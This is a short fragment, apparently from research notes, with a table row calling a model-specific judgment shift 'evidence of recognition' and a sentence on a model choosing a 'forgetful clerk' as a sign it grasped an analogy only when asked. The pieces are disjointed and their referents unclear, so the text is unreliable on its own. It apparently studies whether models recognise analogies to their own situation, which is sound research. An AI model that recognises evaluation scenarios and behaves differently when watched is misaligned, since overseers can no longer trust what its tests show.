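| The exchange affects judgments about the model but not about the nurse, and changing the examples makes no difference | Evidence of recognition |

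If the model chooses the forgetful clerk even though the two clerks score the same, it may have worked out the analogy only in response to the question.
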